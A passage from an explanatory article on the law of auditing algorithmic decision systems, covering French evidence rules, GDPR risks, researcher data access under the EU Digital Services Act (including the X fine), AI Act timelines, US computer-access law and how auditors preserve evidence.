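| Permission | Often uses real people's data, so privacy and copyright law may apply | Can use invented inputs, but tends to need more queries |
| Admission | At risk if the auditor had no right to use the data | Fewer problems with the data, but a breach of terms still counts against it |
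| Weight | A person can check the violation by hand | The conclusion rests on an inferred model, which a judge may discount |

### Whether the auditor may run the test

A regulator can use its legal powers to test a system, and a contract with the provider can give a private auditor similar freedom. Anyone else risks legal action, even if the audit exposes an offence. French law also requires claimants to have something to gain or lose from a case. A refused loan applicant meets this requirement when suing the lender, but that doesn't give the applicant a right to audit the lender.

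The inputs create further legal risks, so a technically simpler audit can be legally riskier. Submitting real CVs counts as processing personal data under the GDPR, which allows fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of turnover. In France, collecting personal data by fraudulent, unfair or unlawful means can also bring five years in prison and a fine of 300,000 euros. Copyright and database rights may also protect the inputs. EU law has an exception for scientific data mining, but only for researchers who had lawful access to the data.

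This pattern has exceptions. Matte and colleagues' cookie audit checked a predicate by crawling websites, while ProPublica's exploratory analysis of COMPAS used real defendants' records. The source of the inputs matters more than the type of audit. Someone auditing a lender can test a predicate with pairs of invented applicants, without using anyone's personal data. But invented applications contain false statements, which the lender's terms may forbid.

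Auditors can't count on whistleblower protection. The EU's 2019 directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, which seems to exclude outside researchers. Member states can extend the protection, so it varies by country.

### Necessity and proportionality

French civil courts traditionally rejected evidence that a party had obtained unfairly, such as recordings from a camera that an employer hadn't told staff about. Le Merrer and colleagues explain that a judge may still admit such evidence if it is necessary and proportionate. It is necessary if the claimant had no other way to support the claim. To decide whether it is proportionate, the judge weighs the rights that the auditor infringed against what is at stake for the claimant. In December 2023 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, confirmed in a plenary ruling that civil courts may admit unfairly obtained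 evidence if it meets conditions like these.

Judges apply these tests to the facts of each case, so no audit design guarantees admission. But if a less intrusive audit could have answered the same question, the judge has a reason to reject the evidence. For a lender suspected of ethnic discrimination, the options might be:

| Design | Intrusion | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Submit 5,000 real people's financial details, copied from the web | Uses personal data without consent and may break the lender's terms | Invented applicants would have served the same purpose |
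| Submit 7,012 invented applications | May break the lender's terms | Excessive, unless the claim concerns the size of the approval gap |
| Submit 300 pairs of invented applications that differ only in ethnicity | May break the lender's terms, with far fewer applications | Can't show the overall gap between groups |

The least intrusive design that works depends on the claim. If the rule forbids different decisions for matched applicants, the third design may be enough. If the rule limits the approval gap to 5 points, the auditor needs a larger sample and can use the sample-size formula to justify it. An audit that is too small is also hard to defend, because it infringes the lender's rights without settling the claim.

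Asking the provider for permission or data first helps to show necessity, since a refusal rules out one alternative. However, the request warns the provider, which could then prepare special answers. An auditor who skips the request should be ready to explain why a warning would have made the evidence unreliable.

### How much weight the result carries

French law fixes the weight of some kinds of evidence, but judges decide how far to trust the results of an algorithm. Le Merrer and colleagues expect the results of predicate audits to carry as much weight as the same evidence collected by hand. If a script finds a clause that consumer law bans, anyone can confirm it by reading the contract. The provider can still argue that the auditor's formula misstates the law.

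A breach of a limit on the demographic parity gap is harder to prove in this way, because no single application can establish it. The court has to accept the sample and the statistics, or appoint an expert to repeat the sampling and analysis.

Exploratory audits add another inference, from a surrogate to the provider's system. Le Merrer and colleagues knew of no court that had decided how to treat such evidence. They compare it to DNA, which can be strong evidence in a paternity case but may be only secondary in a criminal trial. For now, they see exploratory audits mainly as a way to alert the public. An auditor who wants to go to court can turn the surrogate's main prediction into a predicate and look for direct violations.

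### Access to platforms under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), still a proposal when Le Merrer and colleagues wrote, now gives some researchers a right of access. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population uses each month, so they don't cover an ordinary lender. The services covered include TikTok, X, Shein and Booking.com (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission added ChatGPT in August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*).

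Article 40 of the DSA offers two routes:

| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Publicly accessible on the platform | Not public |
| Who assesses the request | The platform | A national regulator |
| In use since | August 2023 | 29 October 2025 |
| Must the researcher belong to a research organisation? | No | Yes |

The second route opened when a delegated act setting out the detailed procedure came into force (European Commission's *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms* (2025)). Under the Irish regulator's guidance (Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*), the data must be limited in scope, necessary and proportionate to the research, so a researcher has to justify the scale of a request here too. Both routes concern access to data, and neither expressly allows auditors to open fake accounts or submit invented applications.

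#### The case against X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers, in its first decision that a platform had broken the Digital Services Act. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the reasoning. For five months after the duty to give researchers access to data took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it approved 4.7% of applications. The Commission found that X couldn't charge eligible researchers for public data, or reject them because they worked outside the EU.

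It also found that a contractual ban on scraping directly contradicts Article 40(12). Eligible researchers can start scraping without asking first, although the platform may block them until they show that they qualify. They must also be able to keep the data secure and confidential.

Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's case. X has agreed in an action plan to stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping public data. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), dated 16 July, X has six months to carry out this and other changes. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) point out in *What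 X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that X promised only to remove the contractual ban, so it could still use technical measures to block scrapers.

Researchers have also enforced Article 40(12) themselves. In February 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Berlin ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International access to public data for a study of the Hungarian elections. The court found the request necessary and proportionate because it covered only public data from January to June, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026), whose writers work for the claimant and an organisation that supported its case. The non-profit had lost an earlier case because it waited too long to sue. Other German courts don't have to follow the ruling, and Peers notes that the case law hasn't yet settled whether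 individuals can enforce the DSA in court.

Lawful access can still produce incomplete evidence. Bekavac and Palmieri used sock puppets to record what Instagram and TikTok showed users around two elections, then requested the same posts through the platforms' research interfaces. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49.35% of the posts shown to the accounts. TikTok's interface returned 32 of the 186 data fields that its website sends to a browser. Many of the missing fields concerned moderation and ranking, so an auditor who relied on the interface could miss the behaviour under investigation.

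#### Independent audits under Article 37

Article 37 requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. These auditors have permission and inside access, but Bekavac and Palmieri report that the audits of systemic risks have mostly checked procedures. After X received the only critical report of the first round, it switched auditors.

A regulator can reach its own view when a company cites an independent audit. X defended its advertising database partly by making a claim about such an audit's conclusions. The European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) addressed that claim before finding a breach. An outside audit that compares the platform's data with what users see could provide evidence that a check of procedures misses.

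### What the AI Act will add

The EU's AI Act will matter more for the lender, because it treats credit scoring that can deny people loans as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page also lists CV-sorting software as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems will have to keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. Authorities could use these records to check whether the lender treated an auditor the same way as its customers. The Act doesn't give outside auditors a general right to see the records or query the system.

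These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, follow on 2 August 2028. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because technical standards were late.

Le Merrer and colleagues hoped such standards would give auditors more precise rules to test and perhaps make certified audit methods more persuasive in court. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had been published.

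### Access law in the United States

In the United States, the main legal obstacles for outside auditors are terms of service and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. In 2020, a federal district court ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that researchers who planned to test recruitment sites for discrimination using fake profiles would not commit a crime under the Act merely by breaching the sites' terms. The Supreme Court read the Act narrowly the next year in *Van Buren v. United States*, but how far it covers restrictions that exist only in terms of service remains contested, according to ConductAtlas's notes on X's terms.

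Even if an audit isn't a crime, the provider can close the auditor's accounts or sue for breach of contract. LinkedIn lost an appeal over whether it could block the company hiQ from scraping public profiles, but a court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. American researchers who study risks in the EU may be able to use Article 40(12), since the Commission says they don't have to be based there.

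### What to preserve as evidence

The auditor should keep proof of any authorisation, such as a contract, a regulator's mandate or an approved data request, together with the terms of service in force on the day of the test. Before starting, an auditor without permission should write down which less intrusive designs they considered and why these wouldn't work. Dated requests and refusals help to show that the test was necessary and that the auditor acted promptly.

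The original answers are better evidence than a spreadsheet made from them, because the provider may dispute how the auditor extracted the figures. Besides keeping the records needed for a rerun, the auditor should publish a hash of the files on the day of collection. A hash can't show that the files were genuine to begin with, but an independent witness can help establish this. In France, a *commissaire de justice*, a public officer who certifies facts for use in court, can visit a website and record what it displays.

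The witness should reproduce the violation before the provider corrects it. For the flight site, the auditor's instructions could be a route, a date and the two flights that appear in the wrong order. If the fault is intermittent, the auditor should also tell the witness how many searches to run. Reproducing a parity gap requires a full new sample, so the auditor should supply the program that selects the applicants as well as the original data. If the applicants are invented, the auditor can give every application to the court and the lender without disclosing anyone's personal data.
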